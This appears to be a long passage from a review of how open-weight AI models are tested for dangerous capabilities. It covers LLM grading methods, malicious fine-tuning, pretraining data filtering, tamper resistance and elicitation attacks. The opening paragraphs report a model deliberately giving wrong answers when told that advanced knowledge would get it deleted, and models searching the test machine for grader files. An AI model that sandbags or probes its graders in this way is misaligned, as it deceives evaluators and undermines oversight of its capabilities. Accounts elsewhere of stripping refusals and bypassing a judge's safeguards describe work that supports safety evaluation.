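A score also understates a model's ability if the model holds back. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a model may underperform when it recognises a test of dangerous capability, so a drop in results could be an artefact of the test. When Reflection AI researchers told Beam, an open-weight model, that advanced knowledge would lead to its deletion, it gave wrong answers often enough for them to study the behaviour. GLM-5.3-Flash, a model of similar size, rarely did so. A separate model monitoring Beam detected the behaviour with high accuracy. The threat was artificial and would not appear in an ordinary biology exam, but the experiment shows that a low score does not always reflect a lack of knowledge.

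Evaluators often look for test recognition by counting how often a model mentions being tested. In most of Reflection AI's safety tests, Beam mentioned this about as often as in ordinary conversations, and much less often than Thinking Machines' Inkling 1T. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured recognition in open models in six ways and found that the results were barely correlated, so a low result on one measure is weak evidence about the others.

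It is less clear how much models' answers change when they recognise a test. That paper found a measurable effect on safety behaviour, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Much of this research concerns whether models behave well under observation, not whether they hide what they know about virology.

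Models can also lower their scores by guessing wrong about how they will be graded. During the ABC-Bench tasks, Beam and Inkling 1T searched the test computer for files that might reveal how the grader worked, but found nothing useful. In the DNA-screening task, Beam often assumed that the evaluator would not try to reconstruct the original sequence, and submitted plans that earned little or no credit, which partly explains its low average.

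### How to mark a long answer

A program can check a multiple-choice answer or a captured flag, but it can't easily check several pages of instructions, where one wrong detail may make the whole procedure fail. Developers usually use another language model to grade these instructions, so their results depend on which errors that model detects.

Kaunismaa and colleagues examined the problem using eight chemical-weapons tasks from an earlier study, which had scored answers with a keyword rubric. To build the rubric, that study's researchers generated many good answers with a version of Claude 3.6 Sonnet that did not refuse, then listed the technical terms that appeared frequently, such as temperatures and reagents. They scored other answers by how many of these terms appeared. In a baking test, for example, the list might include yeast, kneading and 220 °C. A recipe containing all three terms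 would get full marks even if it said to dissolve the yeast in boiling water, which would kill it.

Kaunismaa and colleagues replaced the list with what they call an anchored comparison. They took reference answers, or anchors, from two strong models and had a language model identify three or four subgoals that all of them shared. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then rated the new answer and an anchor from 1 to 5 on each subgoal. The final score adds the average difference to 4:

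score = 4 + average of (rating of the answer − rating of the anchor)

The scale therefore runs from 0 to 8, and 4 means the answer is as good as the anchors. Suppose the judge gives the yeast-killing recipe 1 for making the dough, 2 for letting it rise and 4 for baking, and gives the anchor 4 each time. The differences are −3, −2 and 0, so the recipe scores about 2.3, although it received full marks under the rubric.

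To test both methods, the researchers had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in good answers by changing temperatures, swapping solvents or reordering steps. A mistake counted as caught only if it lowered the score. The rubrics caught 10.5% of the mistakes. The anchored comparison caught 50.9%, but it still missed more than a quarter of the most obvious ones.

The choice of grader made a great difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the next best of the four that Kaunismaa and colleagues tried, caught only 34.3%. A grader can also be consistent because it overlooks the same things each time. Llama 4 Maverick was the most consistent in one test, with 81% of its points agreeing across repeated gradings of the same answers, but it caught even less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

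The researchers also paid chemistry experts to compare 120 pairs of answers to the four tasks that involved synthesis, and to choose the answer in each pair that was more likely to help a novice succeed. The table gives two measures of how well each method matched the experts' judgement. The rank correlation accounts for how strongly the experts preferred an answer, and 1 would be a perfect match.

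| Method | Agreement with experts' choices | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored comparison | 88% | 0.54 |
| Keyword rubric | 75% | 0.32 |
| Prefer the longer answer | 72% | 0.43 |

The rubric beat choosing the longer answer by about four pairs out of 120, which could easily be chance, and it did worse on the second measure. The anchored comparison was clearly better than both. However, the experts judged the answers by reading them, and nobody tested the instructions in a laboratory. The experts also noticed that the judge sometimes made numerical errors and was too lenient on answers it had already picked as better.

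### Why a rubric favours the model it came from

A keyword list built from one model's answers reflects that model's habits as well as its knowledge. If the model usually recommends a particular solvent, that solvent goes on the list whether or not it is the best choice. A related model will tend to mention the same solvent and get credit for it, while a chemist who uses an equally effective alternative will not.

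Kaunismaa and colleagues showed this using published procedures for making harmless compounds, which experts had vetted for a chemistry journal. They wrote a question to match each article, built rubrics and anchors from models' answers as before, and then graded the article as if a model had written it.

| Source of the answer | Rubric keywords present | Anchored comparison (0 to 8) |
|---|---|---|
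| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.6% | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.1% | 2.6 |
| Published procedure | 40.4% | 4.6 |

The rubric scored expert-vetted procedures no higher than a much weaker model's answers and only half as high as Claude's. The anchored comparison ranked the vetted procedures first. Its anchors probably contained errors too, but the judge could use its own knowledge of chemistry to see that the published version was better, whereas a rubric that checks for listed words misses correct answers that use different ones. The researchers caution that models are probably much worse at these research-level problems than at the weapons tasks, so the experiment is likely to exaggerate the rubric's faults.

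This bias matters most in experiments that train an open-weight model on Claude's answers, because the trained model may pick up Claude's vocabulary faster than its accuracy. Such training closed 61.5% of the gap between Llama 3.3 70B and Claude when measured by the rubric, but only 38.8% when measured by the anchored comparison.

### Retesting with an old grader

The developer of an open-weight model has to repeat the test and compare the scores to learn whether a newer frontier model has made the open-weight model more dangerous. A grader chosen for last year's models may fail to detect this year's improvement, so the obvious approach of reusing the same questions and grader may not work.

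Suppose an open-weight model's instructions contain ten serious mistakes, but only four after the model is trained on a newer frontier model's answers. An attacker following the instructions would benefit from all six corrections. A grader that catches half of all mistakes would find five and then two, an improvement of only three. One that catches a tenth, as the rubrics did, would show an improvement of about half a mistake, which would be too small to distinguish from noise.

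The comparison also becomes less reliable as answers improve. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared answers from Llama 3.3 70B with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 76% of its points agreed across repeated gradings. When it compared Claude's answers with each other, the figure fell to about 60%. A retest often has to detect this kind of small difference between two good answers.

A more capable model may also find a method that the grading does not allow for. Reflection AI's DNA-screening task gave credit for strategies that its rubric covered, and Beam often proposed others. Reflection AI attributes Beam's low score to poor choices and uneven execution, but such a rubric could also give a low score to a good new idea. The graders were three open-weight models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, all of which also took the test. For World-Class Biology, the same three graders had explanations and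 marking criteria written by experts, so the grading depended less on the models' own knowledge. Few dangerous tasks have a vetted answer that a developer could safely give the graders.

Using the newest frontier model as the judge would help, although its safeguards may stop it from assessing hazardous chemistry. Kaunismaa and colleagues had to bypass their judge's refusals. A developer can test any judge by planting mistakes in the newest model's answers and counting how many the judge finds, then asking experts to check a sample. The 120 expert comparisons took about a week and cost $20,545.50, which is little compared with the cost of training a large model. The developer also has to keep its old answers and regrade them with the new judge, because otherwise a higher score could come from the change of judge.

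## Fine-tuning the model for harm before release

Benchmarking a model before release doesn't measure what an attacker could turn it into. To estimate that, OpenAI put gpt-oss through malicious fine-tuning (MFT) in August 2025 and did not release the resulting versions. According to Wallace and colleagues, developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

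### OpenAI's simulated attacker

OpenAI simulated an attacker with expertise, good training software, a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and the ability to collect data on a dangerous subject. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could give an existing one a lot of extra training. For the test, OpenAI used the same software it uses to train its own reasoning models. Few attackers would have software as good, so in that respect the test was harsher than most real attacks would be.

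The main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model did as well as before on general science questions, so an attacker could remove refusals without making the model less capable.

OpenAI then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. It also tracks a third severe risk, AI that speeds up AI research, but left it out because it judged gpt-oss to be far from the danger level. OpenAI was looking for gains in particular dangerous skills. It didn't expect a leap in general ability, since gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

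### Biology

OpenAI trained the biology version to search the web and answer expert questions, some from OpenAI's unpublished collections. In early trials, the model trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI prepared extra training material on that skill. Preparing this material took more expertise than a novice would have, which is one reason Wallace and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what novices could gain.

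They compared the biology version with four other models. One was a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model from the same year, that did not refuse requests. It represented what an attacker might get from a closed service by evading its safeguards. The other three were the open-weight Chinese models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests but finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out.

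| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Clearly higher |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

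Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The released model had refused to answer the long-answer test, but the fine-tuned one scored above the experts' approximate 20%. On ProtocolQA, the model still scored below the expert baseline of 54% after training aimed at that weakness. Taking the most common answer from many copies of the model didn't help either. So the extra training mostly uncovered knowledge that gpt-oss already had, rather than teaching it new knowledge.

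### Hacking

OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model improved slightly on those, but by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3. On the cyber ranges, every model scored zero without hints, including the one trained for hacking.

Removing refusals and adding a browser had helped most in biology, but neither improved results on the hacking tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, and the trained model ignored the browser in 74% of attempts and found something helpful with it in only 4%. Most failures happened because the model misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools, or dropped a promising approach too early, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues tried several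 other methods, including training on solutions from a stronger OpenAI model, but none added more than four percentage points.

The model would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional challenges. An attacker searching a copy of some software for flaws can tolerate that many failures, but one inside a company's live network probably can't, because hundreds of failed attempts would be noticeable.

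### From these scores to a release decision

OpenAI drew two conclusions that need separate support. The first is about absolute danger. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cyber. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The argument is that fine-tuned gpt-oss was, on the whole, no better than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

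That reasoning depends heavily on o3, which was itself close to the threshold. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods before release, noted that o3 beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the exception, so METR made several recommendations about it. OpenAI corrected an early version of the test that overstated performance, then reran all the models.

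METR also asked for clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process. It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss was near o3, but not how far either model was from High. By the time the study appeared, o3 was not OpenAI's most capable model in biology. The company had begun treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025.

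The review had narrow terms. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and its suggestions had to be feasible within fourteen business days. It made seventeen suggestions, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. Nobody asked METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or what would happen if someone with more resources than the assumed attacker improved the model. METR's example is a biology start-up that means no harm but retrains gpt-oss heavily for its own work and then publishes the result, which a novice could download.

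OpenAI's second conclusion was that the release would add only a little to what existing open-weight models made possible. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models it was compared with, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates the rivals' worst case. Correcting the error would strengthen OpenAI's conclusion, because the error makes gpt-oss look more exceptional than it was. The finding also held in their fairer comparison, between models as released and without browsers, where some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

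Other weaknesses of the study may instead have led it to underestimate what a more thorough attacker could achieve. The training data was small and left out important skills; for example, it included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The model's tools were basic, and OpenAI did not try combining gpt-oss with other models or restoring the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training data.

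The two kinds of error affect estimates of marginal and absolute risk differently. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 50, a rival scores 46 as downloaded, and the danger threshold is 54. Giving the rival the same fine-tuning raises its score to 49 and cuts the margin from four points to one. If better data and tools then add six points to each model, the margin is still one point, but both models are over the threshold. Weak elicitation can therefore leave the marginal estimate nearly right while the absolute estimate is badly wrong. For this reason, OpenAI's study is better evidence that gpt-oss was similar to its open-weight rivals than that any of them was safe.

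Both conclusions also depend on when the tests were run. In 2025 no model could finish OpenAI's ranges unaided. A year later the open-weight Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes it as particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack, which takes the kind of persistence that gpt-oss lacked. With models like that available to download, gpt-oss adds less to the danger than it did at release. But testers measured its ceiling using the tools and helper models of 2025. An attacker who retrains the same weights now has much stronger ones, so the old score can't be used to infer today's ceiling.

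### The Inkling models

Thinking Machines is the other American developer known to have fine-tuned an open-weight model for harm before releasing it. It released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July. For each model, it trained variants to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its tests on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reported that the variants gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

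The measurements behind that statement are not public. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) has a long table of ordinary benchmarks but only one sentence on "refusal-suppressed variants", and it gives no scores for them. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) repeats the sentence. Neither document gives the size of the training run, names the dangerous-capability tests or lists the models used for comparison, so readers cannot tell whether "comparable" means a gap of one point or ten.

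The conclusion is still plausible, because Inkling is well behind the open-weight GLM-5.2 in general ability. On the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic subjects, Inkling scored 29.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 40.1%. On a test of command-line work, they scored 63.8% and 82.7%. A model that far behind is unlikely to lead in dangerous abilities, although it could if its training data included a lot of material on a dangerous subject.

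The bigger reservation is that Thinking Machines calls the exercise a study of worst-case capabilities but describes only the equivalent of the first stage of OpenAI's test, the removal of refusals. It mentions no further training in biology or hacking. Removing refusals accounted for a good part of the gain in OpenAI's biology results, so the simpler test has some value. But gpt-oss never refused hacking requests, so the same test there would only have measured the original model again.

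Inkling-Small also warranted a harsher test than the larger Inkling because it is cheaper to run and retrain. In compressed form it runs on a single Nvidia B300 chip, whereas Inkling needs four, and it matches or beats Inkling on several of the coding tests. Having fewer active parameters makes a model cheaper to retrain, so an attacker with a fixed budget could try many more versions of it.

### When fine-tuning misses what a model can do

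A developer that fine-tunes a model and sees no improvement has to decide whether the model lacks the ability or the training failed to bring it out. Researchers call the second case under-elicitation. They study it by deliberately hiding an ability in a model, so that they know which ability the training should bring out.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and two co-authors trained models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it did not. They then used fine-tuning to try to recover the hidden ability without the password. Training on a few good worked examples often restored it fully, and sometimes restored other abilities that the researchers had locked separately. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score attempts, often worked too.

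These results support malicious fine-tuning as a method. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues quote an explanation from Jain and colleagues, who found in 2023 that fine-tuning typically leaves a model's abilities in place under a thin "wrapper". Further training on a relevant task quickly brings those abilities back.

Greenblatt and his co-authors also found that fine-tuning became unreliable when they had no high-quality examples to train on. Developers could lack such examples when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone available to write them, which is the case they should worry about most. Reinforcement learning doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can strengthen an ability only if some of the model's attempts succeed and can be rewarded.

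OpenAI's ranges were close to that situation. The model scored zero on every unaided attempt, so the ranges gave it nothing to learn from, and OpenAI trained it on easier challenges in the hope that the skill would carry over. It still scored zero afterward, but that result does not distinguish well between a model that cannot attack a network and one that never learned how to begin. Its partial successes with hints suggest at least some ability that the score did not capture.

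A developer could test its own method by training a copy of its model to hide a skill it is known to have, then seeing whether the staff who do the malicious fine-tuning can recover it. If they can't, their failure to find danger in the real model is poor evidence that it is safe. Success would show that they can find hidden abilities, but not whether they can add knowledge the model never had, which an attacker would have to supply.

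### Halving the data and removing it

Developers can try to bring about that second situation by leaving hazardous material out of the original training. OpenAI partly did this for gpt-oss by applying its existing filters for hazardous biosecurity content and cutting several biology datasets to about half their usual share. To test the effect of the halving, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had received the full share. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both models, they did about equally well in biology.

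Wallace and colleagues suggest that halving the biology data brought no easy gain in safety, but that an attacker might also gain little by putting the data back. Neither conclusion is firm, since the two models also differed in other ways. Halving is also a weak intervention, because a model that reads ten of twenty documents explaining a laboratory technique can still learn it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and Oxford removed the material from the training data instead. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the filtering. They drew up a list of technical terms from documents about dual-use biology, and their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training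 and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A less strict version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the term list would have removed from the final phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing that training required.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the target subjects, with no observed loss in other areas. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material. The models remained substantially resistant for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of related text, far longer than defences added after the original training had lasted.

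Casper and colleagues suspect that the contrast with gpt-oss is due to implementation details, which developers rarely publish. They also note that the effects of filtering seem to last when a whole scientific domain is removed, but not when the filter targets a narrow topic or an attitude such as a willingness to be rude, presumably because a model can piece those together from the rest of its training data. Size may matter too. Thinking Machines warns that a sufficiently capable model might work out by general reasoning what the filter removed, and O'Brien's models were small and trained only until they could correctly answer half the questions on a multiple-choice biology test.

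### How long removed knowledge stays out

Three hundred million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the text O'Brien's models were originally trained on. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. That computing cost would be trivial for the attacker OpenAI assumes, who has a budget in the millions. The need to find suitable text might stop an attacker, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is. O'Brien and colleagues also found that none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then gave it relevant documents to consult.

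Later experiments suggest ways to make harmful fine-tuning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and used a model's original training to make it bad at a subject, with medical text as a harmless substitute. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than twenty times as much medical text to bring this model up to the level of an unfiltered one as they needed for a model that had only been filtered. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports an encouraging trend in models that work with protein sequences. The researchers withheld viral proteins from models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters, and the larger the model, the harder it was to restore what was missing. Both studies used models far smaller than the ones companies now release.

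The most serious challenge comes from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They asked whether removing information can guarantee that recovery will be slow. Let T be the number of training updates an attacker needs. A developer would like to calculate a guaranteed minimum, B, from how much information about the dangerous subject remains in the model, so that

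B ≤ T

for any attack of a given kind. The trouble is that the same model can exist in many numerical forms that give identical answers and contain identical information. Two radios can play the same station although one needs a single turn of the dial to reach the next station and the other needs twenty. Since the information is the same in every form, B has to be the same too, and it can be no larger than the T of the fastest form. Rosati and colleagues constructed a simple mathematical model with no information about the target at all that an attacker could still train in one update. A guarantee that rests on missing information alone can therefore be worth almost nothing.

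They then tested O'Brien's own models. Each run fine-tuned a model on biology questions for 293 updates, and each figure below is an average over three runs. "Converted" means the researchers had rewritten the weights in an equivalent form, which required almost no resources and didn't change the model's answers.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
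| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, converted to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, converted to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Before the conversion, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one, as O'Brien and colleagues had found. The conversion erased that difference on the training questions. An unfiltered model could also be made to look more resistant than a filtered one, even though it had lost no knowledge. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for such changes.

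That goes somewhat further than their numbers support. A model can do well on its training questions by memorising them, so the new questions are the better measure of recovered knowledge. On those, the converted filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one. With three runs and this much variation, the gap may be real or due to chance. The runs were also short compared with O'Brien's 10,000 steps. But the experiment shows that part of the measured durability came from the form of the weights, and that a developer who tries only one form can mistake that durability for a lack of knowledge.

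Earlier durability tests had been misleading. Casper and colleagues cite 2024 work by Xiangyu Qi and others that re-examined defences whose inventors had reported them as lasting. The results depended heavily on ordinary attack settings, and a safeguard that withstood one kind of modification could fail against another. Some of the defences that held had damaged the model's general knowledge and fluency. The inventors had generally tested against attacks much like those they had trained their models to resist. A developer who reports that a safeguard survived a certain number of steps has tested it against only one attacker. The figure becomes an estimate of the worst case only after people using other methods have tried to defeat the safeguard.

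### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

In October 2026, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and published a comparison with a version trained on it. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this improvement to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

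Moonshot's in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
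| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open-weight model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking data kept | 90.5% |

The new model gained 48 points on its predecessor with the removal and would have gained 57 without it, so about five-sixths of the increase remained. Even the nine-point difference may be unreliable. All four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21. If the test had 21 tasks, the two versions of K3.1 Pro solved 17 and 19, and luck could easily explain a difference of two.

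ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot met this aim by its own standard, since it considers the best closed models to be further ahead. Curbing the model's hacking ability also took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open-weight model to just below it. These comparisons concern how much the release adds to what other models can already do. In absolute terms, anyone can now get a model that exploits four out of five recent flaws and that matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

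It is also unclear whether this modest reduction would survive an attacker's fine-tuning. Neither Constantin nor Maier mentions any attempt by Moonshot to train the skill back in, and the published comparison covers only the two finished versions. OpenAI's hacking version of gpt-oss gained almost nothing from extra practice, which suggests that restoring the lost points might take real effort. But Kimi's launch announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and the removal Maier describes applied to the later stages of training, so the model probably retained whatever K3 had learned about security from its original training data. O'Brien's models, by contrast, were never trained on the relevant material.

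Developers who test tamper resistance usually have to guess how capable a model would have been without the safeguard, but Moonshot had the unfiltered version and its score. It could have fine-tuned the filtered model before 4 November and recorded how much training it took to raise its score from 81% to 90.5%.

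## Experiments in which a frontier model's outputs train the open-weight model

A developer that tests its own model by fine-tuning it for harm has to decide what data an attacker would use. OpenAI used its own collections of biology and hacking material, and Moonshot could have used the security data it had removed. An attacker without such a collection can instead fine-tune the open-weight model on a frontier model's answers to harmless questions in a neighbouring subject, which is called an elicitation attack. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Kaunismaa and colleagues measured how much this attack improves the open-weight model at harmful tasks and how much of the improvement comes from the frontier model.

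### Four models, eight tasks and two baselines

The study covered Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, Gemma 2 27B from Google, and Qwen 2.5 72B from the Chinese company Alibaba. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the teacher model in the main experiment. After training, each open-weight model attempted eight tasks on making, processing or handling chemical weapons. A judge model scored the instructions it wrote by anchored comparison on the scale from 0 to 8 described earlier.

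A higher score after training could have causes other than the teacher's knowledge. Some hazardous information might have been in the training data, so the researchers discarded anything they judged useful for weapons. A real attacker would have no reason to filter the data, but the filtering means that the measured gain came from harmless chemistry.

Training on examples might also help regardless of who wrote them. To check this, the researchers trained each open-weight model on material it had written itself. They trained another version on open textbooks, from high-school to undergraduate level, to see whether Claude's material added anything beyond public information. The textbooks came to 14 million tokens, compared with 9.7 million from Claude and 7.1 to 8.9 million from the open-weight models, so Claude's advantage can't be due to a much larger quantity of text.

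Both baselines produced small gains or made the models worse. Only training on Claude's answers helped all four models. However, undergraduate textbooks leave out the specialist literature, so they are an easier baseline to beat than the library a determined attacker would use. The experiment shows that Claude's answers taught the models more than textbooks did, but not that they added to everything already in print.

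Length was the other possible cause, because the judge tends to reward longer answers for their extra detail. On the task where this effect was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, another thousand characters raised the score by about 0.14 points. If training had only lengthened Llama's answers to that task from about 4,000 characters to 8,000, the length of Claude's, it would have appeared to close 44% of the gap between the two models without any improvement in the chemistry. That is more than the effect reported for Llama in the main experiment. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore aimed for an average of 6,200 characters in both the training examples and the answers they graded, and excluded answers far from this length.

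### Performance gap recovered

The study reports its results as performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (m(F) − m(W)) / (m(S) − m(W))

Here m is the score on the test being used. W is the weak model, which is the open-weight model with its refusals removed but no further training. F is the same model after fine-tuning. S is the strong model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answering without its safeguards. The numerator is the change in the open-weight model's score from fine-tuning, and the denominator is the initial gap between its score and the strong model's. A PGR of 0% means that fine-tuning didn't change the score, and 100% means that the fine-tuned model matched the strong one. PGR is negative if fine-tuning lowers the score and above 100% if the fine-tuned model outscores the strong one.

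Kaunismaa and colleagues equate 0.14 points with recovering about 11% of the gap, which implies a gap of roughly 1.3 points on the eight-point scale. Recovering 39% of that gap is therefore an improvement of about half a point.

The researchers calculated PGR for each task and averaged the results with equal weight. They left out any task on which Claude didn't beat the untrained open-weight model by at least four standard errors, a measure of the noise in the scores. This is sensible because dividing by a gap close to zero gives meaningless percentages. But a developer can't use the same filter to decide which tasks matter for safety. If its model already matches the frontier model on a dangerous task, the filter excludes that task, even though it may be the most worrying one.

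### How the teacher and the subject changed the result

In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap, the most of the four models, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, recovered 24.7%. The researchers then varied the teacher and the training material, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. Every percentage below is calculated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model, including the one for the newer teacher.

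| Training material for Llama 3.3 70B | Teacher | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry, main experiment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8% |
| Harmless chemistry, newer teacher | Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |
| Chemical-weapons material | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |
| Harmless organic synthesis | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.7% |
| Organic chemistry without synthesis | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.6% |
| Biology | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.9% |
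| Inorganic chemistry | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.2% |
| Inorganic synthesis | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.4% |

Changing the teacher model had the largest effect. Newer models from both Anthropic and OpenAI produced better students, although every student started from the same Llama weights. With Claude 4 Opus as teacher, Llama came close to the performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been a leading model less than a year earlier.

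But the improvement was uneven. On one task, Llama recovered about 180% of the gap, far surpassing Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If all eight tasks counted towards the 71.1% average, the other seven averaged only about 56%. A developer that looked only at the average would miss the task where its model had improved most.

The comparison between harmful and harmless material measures the effect of the teacher's safeguards. Safeguards that force an attacker to use harmless questions cut recovery by about a third, from 50.9% to 33.7%. The researchers had removed every example that mentioned a chemical from the eight test tasks, so the version trained on weapons material had not simply memorised the answers. Even that version closed only half the gap, so most of what Llama failed to learn could not be learned through this kind of training, even without the safeguards.

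Training on the newer teacher's harmless answers also produced more uplift than training on the older teacher's harmful ones. When a company releases a better model, attackers can therefore gain more by training on its outputs, even if its safeguards are as strict as before.

Training material helped less when it was less related to the target. Answers about inorganic chemistry closed much less of the gap than answers about organic chemistry, even though the two sets were similar in length and layout, so Llama can't have improved just by copying Claude's writing style. Biology answers appear to have helped slightly more than inorganic chemistry answers, but the difference is within the noise.

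Kaunismaa and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging for defenders, since a frontier company might have to restrict only a narrow range of harmless expertise. For the developer of an open-weight model, the test result can depend on the choice of training material. A developer could train its model on a strong teacher model's general science answers, see almost no change, and wrongly conclude that the model was hard to improve.

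### More examples, and what the model learned from them

The researchers also varied the number of training examples, up to 10,000. More data helped on average. Performance on three of the tasks kept improving up to the largest set, while on some others it had levelled off by 500 examples. This is the weakest of their results on what makes the attack stronger, because this early experiment lacked the length controls and they couldn't afford to repeat it. Some of the apparent gain may come from longer answers.

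They also asked whether Llama had learned new facts. For four tasks that required a particular sequence of reactions, they collected forty answers before training and forty after, and counted how many used a correct sequence.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 11% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 16% | 17% |

Kaunismaa and colleagues emphasise Task 5, where the model began to give a correct sequence that it had never given before. This would be worrying if it held up, because the training data contained only harmless compounds. But with forty answers, a rise from none to four or five could be chance. The loss on Task 4 is much less likely to be due to chance.

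Most of the tasks with the smallest gains involved synthesis, which depends on knowing such sequences. When the researchers supplied a correct sequence, the fine-tuned model generally used it at least as well as the original did. These results suggest that Llama became better at working through chemistry and writing it up, but gained little reliable knowledge of specific facts. To find the worst case, a developer should therefore also test the fine-tuned model with reference documents, because an attacker could supply facts that the training did not.

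### Why the ceiling has to stay fixed

PGR is easy to misread when the strong model changes. Suppose an open-weight model scores 1 on some scale of dangerous capability, and the best frontier model scores 3. Fine-tuning on the frontier model's answers raises the open-weight model to 1.78. The numbers are illustrative, but they give a result close to the one for Llama:

(1.78 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 39%

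A year later, a new frontier model scores 5. Fine-tuning the same open-weight model on its answers gives a score of 2.42. Measured against the new model, the recovery is:

(2.42 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 36%

The open-weight model's gain has nearly doubled, from 0.78 points to 1.42, even though the percentage has fallen. A reader who saw only the two percentages might think the attack had become slightly weaker. If the danger threshold is a score of 2, the model was below it with the first teacher and is above it with the second. Measured against the old ceiling of 3, the recovery is 71%, which reflects the increase.

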